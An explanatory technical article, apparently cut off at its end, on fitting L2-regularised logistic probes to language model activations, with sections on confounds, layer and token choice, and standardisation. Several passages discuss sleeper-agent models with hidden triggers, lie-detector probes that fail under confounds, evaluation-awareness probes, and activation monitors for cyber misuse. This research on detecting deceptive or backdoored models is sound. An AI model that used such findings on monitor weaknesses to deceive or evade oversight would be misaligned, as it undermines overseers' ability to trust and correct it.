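# L2-regularised logistic regression probes for finding concept directions in language model activations

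## Activations, linear probes and sparse autoencoders

A logistic regression probe is a linear classifier that researchers train on a language model's internal activations to predict whether the text contains some concept, such as a false statement or a request for help with a cyberattack. The language model stays frozen. Training produces one weight for each activation coordinate, and users of probes often treat the resulting weight vector as the model's own direction for the concept. How far they can trust this interpretation depends on how the probe is fitted. Activations have thousands of coordinates and labelled examples are usually few, so many different directions separate the training examples perfectly. The L2 penalty, which is proportional to the squared length of the weight vector, helps determine which direction training produces. Sparse autoencoders, which learn a dictionary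 of directions without labels, are the main alternative.

### Activations and directions

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer and each token it computes a vector of d numbers. That vector is the activation, x. Most probing work takes it from the residual stream, the running total to which every layer of a transformer adds its output. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, write one layer's update as

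new x = old x + attention output + MLP output

where attention moves information between tokens and the MLP, a small feed-forward network, transforms each token's vector separately. The activation at layer 12 is therefore the token's initial embedding plus everything that twelve layers have added to it. Single coordinates of this stream have no special standing. One could rotate the whole space, adjust the surrounding weights to match, and get the same model, which is why people look for concepts along arbitrary directions.

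To say that a model represents a concept as a direction is to say that the activation moves along one fixed vector as the concept gets stronger, and that the contributions of different concepts add up:

x = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ

Here zᵢ is the strength of feature i in the text and aᵢ is its vector. As Elhage, Hume and colleagues point out in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), the strengths may be very complicated functions of the text. Only the step from strengths to activation is linear. The idea is older than transformers. In word embeddings from 2013, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gave a vector close to the one for "queen".

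Researchers disagree about how generally language models represent concepts as directions. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, separate a strong version of the hypothesis (all features are directions) from a weak one (some are). The strong version is false as it stands, since language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, for example. The weak version has plenty of support, but the results depend a lot on which features researchers look for. Linear probes on a small model that had learned the board game Othello were only 62–75% accurate at telling black pieces from white, but 99% accurate when the labels were changed to "my piece" and "your piece". Word-vector arithmetic is also less reliable than its fame suggests, since one set of embeddings scored 75% on the usual analogy test and under 30% on a larger one. A claim that a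 concept has a direction is therefore best read as applying only to the model, layer and dataset tested, which is roughly what Lee and colleagues recommend.

A space of d dimensions holds only d mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model presumably tracks far more concepts than that. If it gives each concept a direction, some directions must overlap, which is called superposition. Elhage and colleagues showed this in a tiny network that had to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network represented the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was zero 90% of the time, the network represented all five, with their directions spread out as a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, and the cosine of 72 degrees is 0.31. So if only feature 2 is active, at strength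 1, projecting the activation onto feature 1's direction gives 0.31 instead of 0. This error, called interference, is tolerable because sparse features are seldom active together.

The number of nearly perpendicular directions in a d-dimensional space grows exponentially with d. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) showed that if at most k of m features are active at once, on the order of k² log m dimensions are enough for a linear probe to recover every feature to within a fixed error. They also proved that this bound cannot be improved much. An unrestricted decoder needs only about k log(m/k) dimensions, so linear readout requires more. In their analysis, interference is low when the vector used to read one feature is nearly perpendicular to the vectors that represent the others. The representing vectors can still overlap heavily with each other,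 and the best vector for reading a feature may differ from the one that represents it.

Superposition in real language models is well supported but not proven. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) probed for over 100 features in seven models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In the early layers, it found neurons that each fired for many unrelated word sequences, and combinations of these neurons marked compounds like "social security". Barez and colleagues still call superposition a hypothesis, because neurons can respond to unrelated inputs even when a model has enough dimensions.

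### The logistic probe

A probe computes a score from an activation and turns it into a probability:

s = w·x + b

p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ)

The vector w holds the weights, b is an offset, and w·x is the sum of the products of matching coordinates. The second line is the sigmoid function, which converts any score to a number between 0 and 1. A score of zero gives a probability of one half, so the points where w·x + b = 0 form the plane that divides "present" from "absent", and w is perpendicular to it.

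Each training example has a label y, 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is not. Its log loss is

−y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p)

which is small when the probe gives the right label a high probability and grows without limit as the probe becomes confidently wrong. The full objective, in the form that Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RAPTOR*, use for language model activations, is

mean log loss over the training examples + (λ/2)‖w‖²

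where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights and λ is the penalty strength. The offset b goes free. Without the penalty, separable training data (data that some plane classifies without error) would let the weights grow for ever.

As a three-dimensional example, let the activation be x = (2, −1, 0.5), the probe weights w = (0.8, −0.4, 1.0) and the bias b = −1. The score is 1.6 + 0.4 + 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, which the sigmoid converts to a probability of 0.82. The log loss is 0.20 if the concept is present and 1.70 if it is absent. The squared length of w is 1.8, so with λ = 0.1 the penalty (λ/2)‖w‖² adds 0.09. Doubling both w and b leaves the dividing plane where it was, but raises the probability to 0.95 and quadruples the penalty. This rescaling changes how confident the probe is but not what it responds to, so the usual practice is to divide w by its length to get the probe direction, which here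 is (0.60, −0.30, 0.75).

Two measures recur throughout work on probe directions. Cosine similarity compares two vectors by angle alone:

cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. The toy w has a cosine of 0.95 with the vector (1, 0, 1). Random directions tend to be much closer to perpendicular in high-dimensional spaces than in three dimensions. In d dimensions, the cosine between two of them is typically about 1/√d in size, or 0.016 when d is 4,096. A cosine of 0.2 between two probe directions is therefore well above chance, even though the directions are far from identical.

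AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures classification performance as the chance that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one. If two positives score 2.5 and 0.4 and three negatives score 1.0, −0.7 and −1.2, five of the six positive-negative pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5 on average. Changing b or multiplying w by a positive number doesn't change the order of the scores, so a linear probe's AUROC depends only on the direction of w.

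### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) starts from the additive picture of the activation and tries to recover the vectors without being told what any of them stand for. It is a small network that takes in an activation, describes it with a few active units out of a very large set, and rebuilds the activation from that description. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, call the units latents, to keep what the SAE learned apart from whatever features the language model may really have. The encoder and decoder are

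f(x) = JumpReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

Each latent has one row of W_enc as its encoder vector and one column of W_dec as its decoder vector. JumpReLU keeps a value unchanged if it exceeds the latent's own learned threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. If the threshold is 0.9, an input of 1.2 adds 1.2 times the latent's decoder vector to the reconstruction x̂, while an input of 0.7 adds nothing. A latent's two vectors are identical at the start of training and then diverge, with no constraint keeping them equal.

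The L0 of f(x) is the number of latents active at once. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty proportional to L0. Early SAEs were instead trained with a penalty on the total size of the latent activations, which also shrank activations that should have been large. Lieberum and colleagues released more than 400 SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, with dictionaries of roughly 16,000 to a million latents.

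Sparser SAEs reconstruct activations less accurately. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) includes measurements for JumpReLU SAEs with 4,096 latents at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Replacing the real activation with the reconstruction raised the model's next-token loss by 0.579 with an average of 19 active latents, 0.221 with 75, and 0.007 with 626. L0, the average number of active latents, also affects which features an SAE learns. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) found that an SAE with the wrong L0 learns incorrect features.

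A latent's encoder has the same form as a probe's score, a dot product plus an offset. But a probe is trained on labels for a chosen concept, while an SAE is trained only for reconstruction and sparsity. Whether any latent matches a given concept is therefore a separate question, as Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) stress in their survey of 138 studies, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*.

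### From thermometers to steering vectors

The name "probe" goes back to Alain and Bengio (2016), who studied image classifiers in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They compared probes to thermometers that take readings at many points in a network without disturbing it. On ResNet-50, a standard image network, a probe on the raw input misclassified 99% of validation images. The error fell at almost every block, reaching 31% after the last. The middle layers made the classes more linearly separable even though nobody had trained them to do so. Some layers had millions of coordinates, enough for a probe to fit its training set whatever the layer contained, so Alain and Bengio reduced the number before fitting.

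In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) used a linear classifier for its vector rather than its error rate. They trained it to tell pictures of a concept, such as stripes, from random pictures, and called the vector perpendicular to its dividing plane a concept activation vector. They then tested whether a small step along the stripes vector would raise the network's score for "zebra", and reported the share of zebra photographs for which it did. Because random pictures also yield a vector, they refitted each concept's vector against fresh random pictures, typically 500 times, and kept only concepts whose results differed consistently from an even split. They also sorted pictures by cosine similarity to a vector. Ranking striped images by a "CEO" vector put pinstripes at the top, which suggests that a vector can pick up other features of the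 pictures used to train it.

Both interests continue in current work on language models. For measurement, *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) used a logistic probe to read from a model's activations, before it had produced any reasoning tokens, whether it was going to call an external tool. For monitoring, Google has put probes into its Gemini models to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes suit monitoring because they reuse activations the model has already computed. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) estimated that probes use less than a ten-thousandth of the compute a language model needs to read the same prompts. They also found that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones.

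The newest monitors are no longer purely linear. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) keep the logistic score and the log loss but put a small recurrent network in front. Their monitor caught 93.1% of harmful passages, against 72.7% for a language model reading the text, with both set to flag at most 5% of harmless validation conversations. The drawback is that such a monitor has no single direction in activation space to compare or reuse.

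Steering needs a direction v. It adds a multiple of v to the activation while the model runs, giving x + αv, to try to strengthen a concept or, with negative α, suppress it. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) takes v from a logistic probe's weights in one method and from the mean-difference direction (the average positive activation minus the average negative one) in another, with 50 positive and 50 negative examples. The tool-call study reads with the probe and steers with the mean difference.

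People use a probe direction to classify activations, to identify the concept's own direction, and to change the model's behaviour by adding it to the activations. Success at classifying is weak evidence for the other two. Barez and colleagues describe a test on a "sleeper agent", a model trained to misbehave when a trigger appears, in which a mean-difference direction detected the triggered state with an AUROC above 99%. The direction came from yes-or-no answers to questions such as whether the model was doing something dangerous, and none of these examples included the trigger or the bad behaviour. The researchers who built the probe attributed the result to the two groups of activations lying so far apart that many directions separate them. To identify the concept's own direction, a vector has to match how activations shift when only the concept changes. A layer may also carry information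 that no later layer uses, so the only way to find out whether adding the vector changes the model's behaviour is to add it.

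## Choosing the examples, the layer and the tokens

A probe learns about a concept only from its training examples, so its weights pick up any difference between the positive and negative activations that helps predict the label. A confound is a property that correlates with the label but isn't the concept. Most of the work in building a probe is finding examples, and a place in the model to read their activations, such that the concept is the only difference that helps predict the label.

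### Positive and negative examples

Suppose someone wants a probe for false statements and takes the false ones from a file where every line ends in a full stop and the true ones from a file where no line does. Let the activation have two coordinates. The first is 1 for a false statement and −1 for a true one, and the second is 3 with a full stop and −3 without. Every positive example is then (1, 3) and every negative example (−1, −3). With b = 0, the probe gives positives a score of w₁ + 3w₂ and negatives the opposite score, so all weights with the same w₁ + 3w₂ have the same log loss:

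| Weights | Score on positives | Squared length | What the probe reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | falsehood only |
| (0, 0.33) | 1 | 0.11 | full stop only |
| (0.1, 0.3) | 1 | 0.10 | mostly full stop |

The L2 penalty selects the third row because it has the shortest weight vector. Changing the penalty's strength changes the length of that vector but not its direction, (0.32, 0.95). A penalty on the sum of the absolute weights would select the second row. No penalty can separate the concept from the cue, because a penalty depends only on the weights and the two always agree in the data. Given a false statement without a full stop, (1, −3), the third probe returns 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 and classifies it as true. Adding cases where the concept and the cue disagree helps. With equal numbers of true and false statements, with and without a full stop, the best weight on the full stop is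 zero at any penalty strength.

The penalty favours the cue here because the cue varies more. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) shows that this holds generally. If we rescale every direction to unit variance and rewrite the original L2 penalty in terms of the new weights, each squared weight is divided by that direction's original variance, so the penalty is smaller for high-variance directions.

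If each class comes from a different dataset, class and dataset are perfectly confounded. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, took 250 questions from each of three benchmarks, which represented deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning. They fitted an L2-regularised logistic probe at every layer of Qwen3-14B to predict the type of reasoning. At layer 32 of 40, its cross-validated accuracy was 100%. A probe for the source benchmark was equally accurate because the two sets of labels were identical. Accuracy stayed near perfect on the two benchmarks with four answer options each, so the number of options was not the only cue. They then used linear regression to remove from the activations whatever could be predicted from the source, the number of options and response length. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, where guessing gives 33.3%.

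The regression does not establish their conclusion that format explains the whole separation. Removing everything the source predicts also removes the difference between the class averages. When the class averages are equal, the best linear predictor is a constant, by a theorem that Marks and Tegmark (2023) restate in *The Geometry of Truth*. A real signal for the type of reasoning would therefore have disappeared too, and they acknowledge in their limitations section that this may have happened. The experiment does show that these data cannot be used to separate reasoning from format, and that perfect accuracy did not reveal this problem.

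### Testing for confounds

Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced the best-known check on probes in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes on ELMo, a recurrent language model, to assign each word one of 45 part-of-speech tags. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it fixed, so "cat" might be tagged as a preposition wherever it appeared. Because the tags are random, a probe can do well on this task only by memorising words. Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

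| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, weight matrix limited to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| The same with 40% dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The linear probe and the large hidden-layer probe are equally accurate on the real task, but the hidden-layer probe can memorise almost anything. Dropout, which zeroes random inputs during training and was then the usual remedy, did not reliably make the hidden-layer probes more selective. Smaller hidden layers, fewer training sentences and weight decay (an L2 penalty) each made them more selective, but only at some settings. On a second task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, weight decay of 0.1 raised a hidden-layer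 probe's selectivity from −0.7 to 6.2 and lowered its accuracy by 1.8 points.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) points out that the random labels in control tasks depend on word identity, which activations contain. Success on a control task therefore need not come from the probe alone, as these tasks assume. In that study, a prompting-based method scored 74.48% on a control task, which made it look like the least selective probe, but the study's other experiments suggested the opposite.

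Control tasks also measure memorisation, which is a different problem from confounding. A probe that relies on full stops would still look selective, because it would fail on random labels. *Excess Separability* (2026), which uses probes to detect whether a model has seen a benchmark in training, therefore requires a second control, the strongest classifier that can be built from surface differences between the two sets of texts. A probe's accuracy counts only to the extent that it exceeds both controls.

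In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) tested how well a probe can detect a concept when none of its training images contain it. They trained probes on an image network for 148 concepts, using 50 positive and 50 negative images per concept and no regularisation penalty. For "horse", for example, they trained an ordinary probe, collected 50 horseless images that it misclassified as horses, and used those as the positives for a second probe. When tested on real examples of the concepts, the second kind of probe averaged 74% accuracy, against 81% for the ordinary kind. The mean cosine similarity between the two kinds was 0.62, compared with 0.44 between the ordinary probes for "sink" and "toilet". Some of that similarity comes from the procedure, because the second probe's positives were selected using the first, but the 74% accuracy is harder to attribute to the procedure.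 Much of a probe's accuracy on natural data can come from things that merely accompany the concept, such as fields and fences in pictures of horses.

High accuracy doesn't rule out a confound, even on well-balanced test data. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) illustrates this with two scores, T and T + 0.5N, where T is 1 when the concept is present, N is 1 when a confounding cue is present, and both are otherwise 0. Only the second score changes with the cue, but both have an AUROC of 1, because the second is still at least 1 for every positive example and at most 0.5 for every negative one.

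Klein measured this movement in two language models by changing the cue in a text but not the concept, then dividing the change in the probe's score by the gap between the average positive and average negative scores. Concept and cue agreed in 90% of the training examples. Among Qwen2.5-7B probes that distinguished surgeons' biographies from nurses' with statistically equivalent AUROCs, changing the person's gender moved the score by 9% to 42% of the gap. For probes of whether a restaurant review praised the service, changing only the opinion of the food moved the score by 54% to 83% of the gap.

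A cue's correlation with the label in the training sample mattered more than its correlation in ordinary text. In natural product reviews, first-person wording is unrelated to sentiment, whereas negation is more common in negative reviews. When Klein resampled the reviews so that each cue agreed with the label 90% of the time, first-person wording typically moved the score by 12–17% of the gap and negation by 5–6%. With cue and label uncorrelated in training, the net movement on biographies and product reviews shrank to within 8% in either direction. Some movement remained on restaurant reviews, since the directions for opinions of service and of food had a cosine of 0.65 to 0.83 in the activations themselves.

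An easier check needs no edited texts. The researcher labels the cue on a development set and computes the probe's AUROC only on conflict cases, which are positives without the cue and negatives with it. Selecting the layer, fitting method and penalty by this figure instead of overall AUROC cut the effect of gender on the Qwen biography probes from 22% to 13%, and AUROC fell by only 0.001. The check only works for cues the researcher has already thought of.

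### Matched pairs

It is usually better to prevent confounds with matched pairs than to look for them afterwards. The two texts in a matched pair are alike except for the concept, so topic, length and format cancel out. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) made such pairs automatically by corrupting 50,000 sentences of ordinary text. They inserted random tokens, deleted tokens or shuffled five consecutive tokens in each sentence. A second language model judged about 94% of a sample of the corrupted sentences to be ungrammatical.

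All the negatives in these pairs come from three mechanical operations, so a probe could learn to detect those operations instead of grammaticality. Testing the probe on other data shows whether it learned more than that. On human-made benchmarks, the L2-regularised probes separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences with a higher AUROC than the language model's sentence probabilities did. On pairs where both sentences were grammatical but one was implausible, the probes did worse than the probabilities, as expected of probes for grammar. A probe trained on English activations of Gemma 2 9B reached an AUROC of 0.83 on Swedish, against 0.66 for sentence probability.

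These cues can be subtle, as earlier work on truth probes showed. Marks and Tegmark trained probes on Meta's LLaMA-2 models with statements such as "The city of Baghdad is in China". They drew the wrong countries with the same frequencies as the right ones, so a statement ending in "China" was no more likely to be false than any other. Another cue remained, because a city and its country often occur together in text. The truth of these statements correlated at 0.85 with the probability that the largest model gave them. For the negated statements ("is not in"), the correlation was −0.63, because the model expects "France" after "The city of Paris is not in".

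Training on the statements and their negations together makes the association cue wrong for half the examples, and it improved average accuracy on other datasets. Most of that gain came from other negated statements, so the probe may have benefited from seeing the word "not". Adding "x is smaller than y" to a training set of "x is larger than y" also improved accuracy on the other datasets. Familiar wording is less likely to explain this gain, because none of those datasets resembled the number comparisons. In the two larger models, probes trained on these comparisons were over 95% accurate on statements about Spanish vocabulary. Probes trained to tell likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on datasets where truth and likelihood were opposed.

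Those 2023 results came from simple factual statements. Later lie detectors had a different confound, because a model that answers truthfully is usually also following instructions. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tested probes from earlier work, most of which had an AUROC between 0.86 and 0.94 on a role-play dataset. When the test data separated truth from compliance, all but one fell below chance.

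Deception is hard to edit into a text, so researchers often vary the instructions instead. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, gave the model the same factual statement as its reply under two prompts, one telling it to pretend to be an honest person and the other a deceptive one. They trained 2,000 logistic probes on Gemma 2 9B with different prompt pairs, sets of facts, layers and token selections, and worked out how much of the variance in AUROC each choice explained:

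| Choice | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt pair | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Set of facts | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Tokens | 0.6% | 0.3% |

These shares depend on how widely each choice varied. The Gemma experiment, for example, covered only layers 20, 25 and 31 of 42. The prompt pair clearly matters a great deal, though, and a pair that works well for one kind of deception can work poorly for another. On ten test datasets of model-generated replies, the standard honest-or-deceptive pair gave a mean AUROC of 0.689. The pair that did best on a validation set reached 0.721. Picking the best pair for each dataset after seeing the results gave 0.797, which is an upper limit rather than a fair estimate. The largest gain was on questions where the model is under pressure to lie about facts it knows. The standard probe scored 0.374 on these, worse than guessing, while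 a probe trained on prompts about lying under pressure scored 0.697.

Probes trained and tested on the same dataset, by contrast, had an AUROC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. So some direction separates honest from deceptive replies almost perfectly in each of those nine, but it is often not the direction found from the instruction prompts. These probes may not have found deception either, because each could have used any cue specific to its dataset.

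Natarajan and colleagues take the dominance of the prompt as a sign that the probes detect the intent to deceive, but probes that detected the prompt's wording would give much the same result. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) gives reason to suspect the wording, at least for mean-difference directions and a different concept, the model's awareness of being evaluated. Noël wrote six prompts that announce a test and six that suggest ordinary use, wrapped the same tasks in all 36 combinations, and computed a direction from each in ten models. Two directions from the same wording but different tasks had a cosine of 0.9995, while two from different wordings had a cosine of 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees.

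With the test prompt fixed, evaluation awareness appeared to rise with model size across four Qwen2.5 models under one wording of the ordinary-use prompt (a correlation of 0.94) and to fall under another (−0.82). *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) raises the related possibility that probes on Llama 3.1 8B responded to the typical layout of benchmark questions. A sensible precaution is to train on many differently worded pairs and test on wordings that the probe has not seen.

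### Class balance and number of examples

Positive examples are often scarce, especially for rare misbehaviour. With 5 positives and 1,750 negatives, a probe that gives every text the same low probability of being positive has a mean log loss of only 0.02, compared with 0.69 for the equivalent probe on balanced data. Finding the positives can therefore reduce the loss by at most 0.02, and even a mild L2 penalty can outweigh that gain. Class weighting corrects this by multiplying each example's loss by a weight for its class. The "balanced" setting in the Python library scikit-learn sets this weight to the total number of examples divided by twice the number in the class, which here is 175.5 for positives and 0.5 for negatives. The mean-difference direction needs no such correction, because it averages each class separately.

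The other option is to discard negatives until the classes are the same size. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, compared this with keeping all the negatives, on spam detection with Gemma 2 9B and on honesty with Llama 3.3 70B. They kept up to 1,750 negatives for spam and 340 for honesty. For the linear probes they used a weighted loss, which had worked better than sampling the rare class more often. With 1 to 10 positives, keeping all the negatives raised the AUROC of the five best probes by an average of 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on honesty. With 50 to 150 positives, the gain was at most 0.007.

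The extra negatives fit the probe more closely to the ordinary examples in that dataset, which may not help on other datasets. When Tyagi and Heimersheim tested the email probes on text-message spam, keeping all the negatives changed AUROC by only +0.012 with few positives and −0.011 with more. In both cases, it lowered the share of spam caught at a 1% false-alarm rate.

They also had a language model write extra positives from the few real ones. Doubling the positives this way helped about as much as doubling the real examples. Multiplying the positives by 10 or 20 with generated text made the probes worse, probably because they began to learn the generator's style, a new confound. Probes on larger models generally needed fewer positives, though the trend across Qwen3 models was uneven.

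More examples of the same kind soon stop adding information about the direction. In Noël's matched design, the direction from a single task had a cosine of 0.99 with the full set's direction. On another group's contrast set, where the texts varied in form, the cosine for one item was only 0.14. Noël also estimated how reliably such scores rank models, on a scale from 0 to 1. The reliability was 0.018 with one wording and one sample of tasks. Unlimited tasks would raise it to 0.021, and unlimited wordings would raise it to 0.541.

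### The layer

Researchers usually fit a probe at each layer and keep the one that scores highest on development data. The best layer tends to be a middle one, as it was for Wang and colleagues' grammar probes and for most of the lie detectors in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*. Early layers have combined little information from across the text, and late layers are closer to the prediction of the next token.

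The layer can also change which concept a probe finds from the same examples. Marks and Tegmark found that in the early layers of LLaMA-2 13B, the direction from false to true statements about cities was opposite to the corresponding direction for negated statements, as would happen if the model represented association between names in those layers. The two directions became perpendicular in later layers and eventually aligned, as expected of a truth direction. A probe trained only on the affirmative statements could be accurate in both the early and late layers but detect a different property in each.

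Choosing a layer by accuracy alone can lead to the wrong one. In Hewitt and Liang's experiments, a linear probe tagged parts of speech slightly better from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). They argue that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, and that a probe can use it as a shortcut. Comparing layers on conflict cases, or on a dataset built differently from the training set, guards against this better than comparing them on held-out examples from the same source. Because the best score among 40 layers is partly due to luck, the chosen layer then needs a fresh test set.

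### The tokens

A text of 100 tokens gives 100 activations at each layer, but a probe for the whole text needs to produce one score. The simplest solution is to use the last token's activation. In a standard language model, each token's activation depends only on that token and the ones before it, so only the last can reflect the complete text. Marks and Tegmark used the full stop at the end of each statement, after experiments showed that the model's true-or-false answer depended on activations there and at the final word. Activations at the final word sometimes grouped by that word, so statements ending in "China" clustered together whether or not they were true. The full stop is the same token in every statement, so it doesn't add this variation. The largest LLaMA-2 model stored information at the full stop for some datasets but not for others, so anyone training a probe has to check which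 position works for their model.

Taking the mean over all tokens avoids relying on one position. For a linear probe, the score of the mean activation equals the mean of the token scores, so short signals get diluted. If a lie raises the score by 4 on 5 tokens out of 100, the mean rises by 0.2. The maximum token score would keep the whole 4, but it tends to grow with text length, because more tokens mean more chances of a high score by accident. A weighted mean is a compromise. Tyagi and Heimersheim included all four kinds of pooling among their probes.

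Leaving out tokens can help control the concept. Natarajan and colleagues averaged over the reply but dropped its last five tokens, so the probe's input included "The blue whale is the" but not the "largest" or "smallest" that determines whether the statement is true. The probe then had to rely on the effect of the instructions. Even so, token selection explained under 1% of the variance in their results. Changing the tokens also does little to fix badly chosen examples. Noël's directions from different wordings agreed no better at the last token than with the mean (a cosine of 0.35 against 0.37), and Klein's probes remained sensitive to cues at the last token.

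The third approach treats every token as its own training example. This suits labels that belong to tokens, like Hewitt and Liang's parts of speech. If the label applies to the whole text, every "the" in a deceptive reply counts as an example of deception, and long replies count for more than short ones. Tokens from one reply must also stay on the same side of the train/test split. With replies of 100 tokens, the number of examples n grows a hundredfold, although the number of independent texts is unchanged. Since λ = 1/(nC), keeping the same C in scikit-learn then makes the penalty 100 times weaker.

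## Scaling, fitting and choosing the penalty strength

After choosing the examples, layer and tokens, a researcher has to scale the activations, fit the weights and choose the penalty strength. These steps change the probe's direction and can change its accuracy by several percentage points.

### Why a probe needs a penalty

Suppose each of n training examples has a target score, +1 for a positive and −1 for a negative. Matching every target means solving n linear equations in d + 1 unknowns, the probe's d weights and one offset. If n is no larger than d + 1 and the points are in general position (here, none of them lies on the line, plane or higher-dimensional flat through the others), a solution exists whatever the labels are. With d = 4,096, a probe can therefore fit 4,097 examples perfectly even if the labels are random. Random labels are still separable half the time with 8,194 examples,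 and labels that relate to the activations usually stay separable at larger n. Activations are not always in general position. For example, before the first layer, all texts that end in a full stop have the same last-token activation.

Training data is usually separable in practice. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that all 148 of their image concepts were separable with 100 training images each. Gao and colleagues used a linear support vector machine on six text datasets at 28 layers each, and it separated the training data in 152 of the 168 cases. The count ranged from 22 layers for one set of factual statements to all 28 for sarcastic headlines. Zero training error proves that a separating plane exists, so 152 is a minimum. The true count could be higher because some runs gave convergence warnings, and the solver may have stopped before finding a separating plane.

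On separable data the log loss has no minimum. Take a probe whose weight vector has length 1 and which scores every positive at +1 and every negative at −1. Multiplying w and b by a larger and larger number has this effect:

| Multiplier | Mean log loss | Penalty with λ = 0.01 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.313 | 0.005 | 0.318 |
| 3 | 0.049 | 0.045 | 0.094 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.125 | 0.132 |
| 10 | 0.00005 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

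The loss alone keeps falling as the multiplier grows, but the loss plus the penalty is lowest at a multiplier of about 3.4. Without a penalty, the weights grow for as long as the solver runs, and their direction depends on the solver. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues note that stochastic gradient descent moves toward the max-margin direction, whereas Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, reaches noticeably different weights. If λ is above zero and the training set contains both classes, the objective has exactly one minimum, so every solver that runs to completion returns the same probe.

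### Standardisation and the map back

Standardisation puts all coordinates on the same scale before the fit. For coordinate j, with training mean μⱼ and training standard deviation sⱼ, it computes

x′ⱼ = (xⱼ − μⱼ) / sⱼ

The means and standard deviations come from the training examples only, and the same values are used to scale the validation and test examples. This keeps information about the test set from leaking into the fit. A coordinate that never varies has sⱼ = 0, which Gao and colleagues replace with 1.

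The fit returns weights w′ and an offset b′ that work on x′. To get a probe for the original activations, one substitutes the formula for x′ into the score and collects terms:

wⱼ = w′ⱼ / sⱼ

b = b′ − (w₁μ₁ + … + w_dμ_d)

Suppose two coordinates have standard deviations of 10 and 0.5 and the fit returns w′ = (1, 1). Dividing each weight by its coordinate's standard deviation gives the raw weights, (0.1, 2). The cosine between the two vectors is only 0.74, so anyone who skips the division will compare, or steer with, the wrong vector. Checking accuracy won't reveal the mistake, because the standardised probe classifies standardised activations exactly as well as the raw probe classifies raw ones.

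Subtracting the mean helps the solver but doesn't change the best weights, since the unpenalised offset absorbs the shift. Dividing by the standard deviation changes the best weights because it changes how heavily each coordinate is penalised. In the example, moving the score by 1 for each standard deviation takes a raw weight of 0.1 on the first coordinate and 2 on the second. The penalty depends on the squares of these weights, 0.01 and 4, so it is 400 times larger for the second coordinate. After standardisation both weights are 1 and the penalties are equal. Gao and colleagues standardise to stop a few high-variance coordinates from dominating the choice of λ.

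Standardisation can also amplify noise. If a coordinate's small variation is only noise, dividing by a tiny sⱼ can turn a modest w′ⱼ into one of the largest raw weights. The result also depends on the arbitrary choice of coordinates, because rotating the space and standardising again would give a different probe. The whitening that Holstege and colleagues studied avoids this dependence by rescaling directions instead of coordinates, but it needs the covariance of every pair of coordinates. With d = 4,096, this means estimating 8.4 million numbers, often from a few hundred examples.

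### Converting between λ and C

scikit-learn multiplies the loss by C instead of multiplying the penalty by λ. It minimises

C × (sum of the log losses) + ½‖w‖²

Dividing the objective by nC turns the sum of the losses into a mean and leaves a penalty of ‖w‖²/(2nC), so λ = 1/(nC) and a larger C means a weaker penalty.

| Training examples | λ when C = 1 | λ when C = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 10 |
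| 1,000 | 0.001 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.1 |

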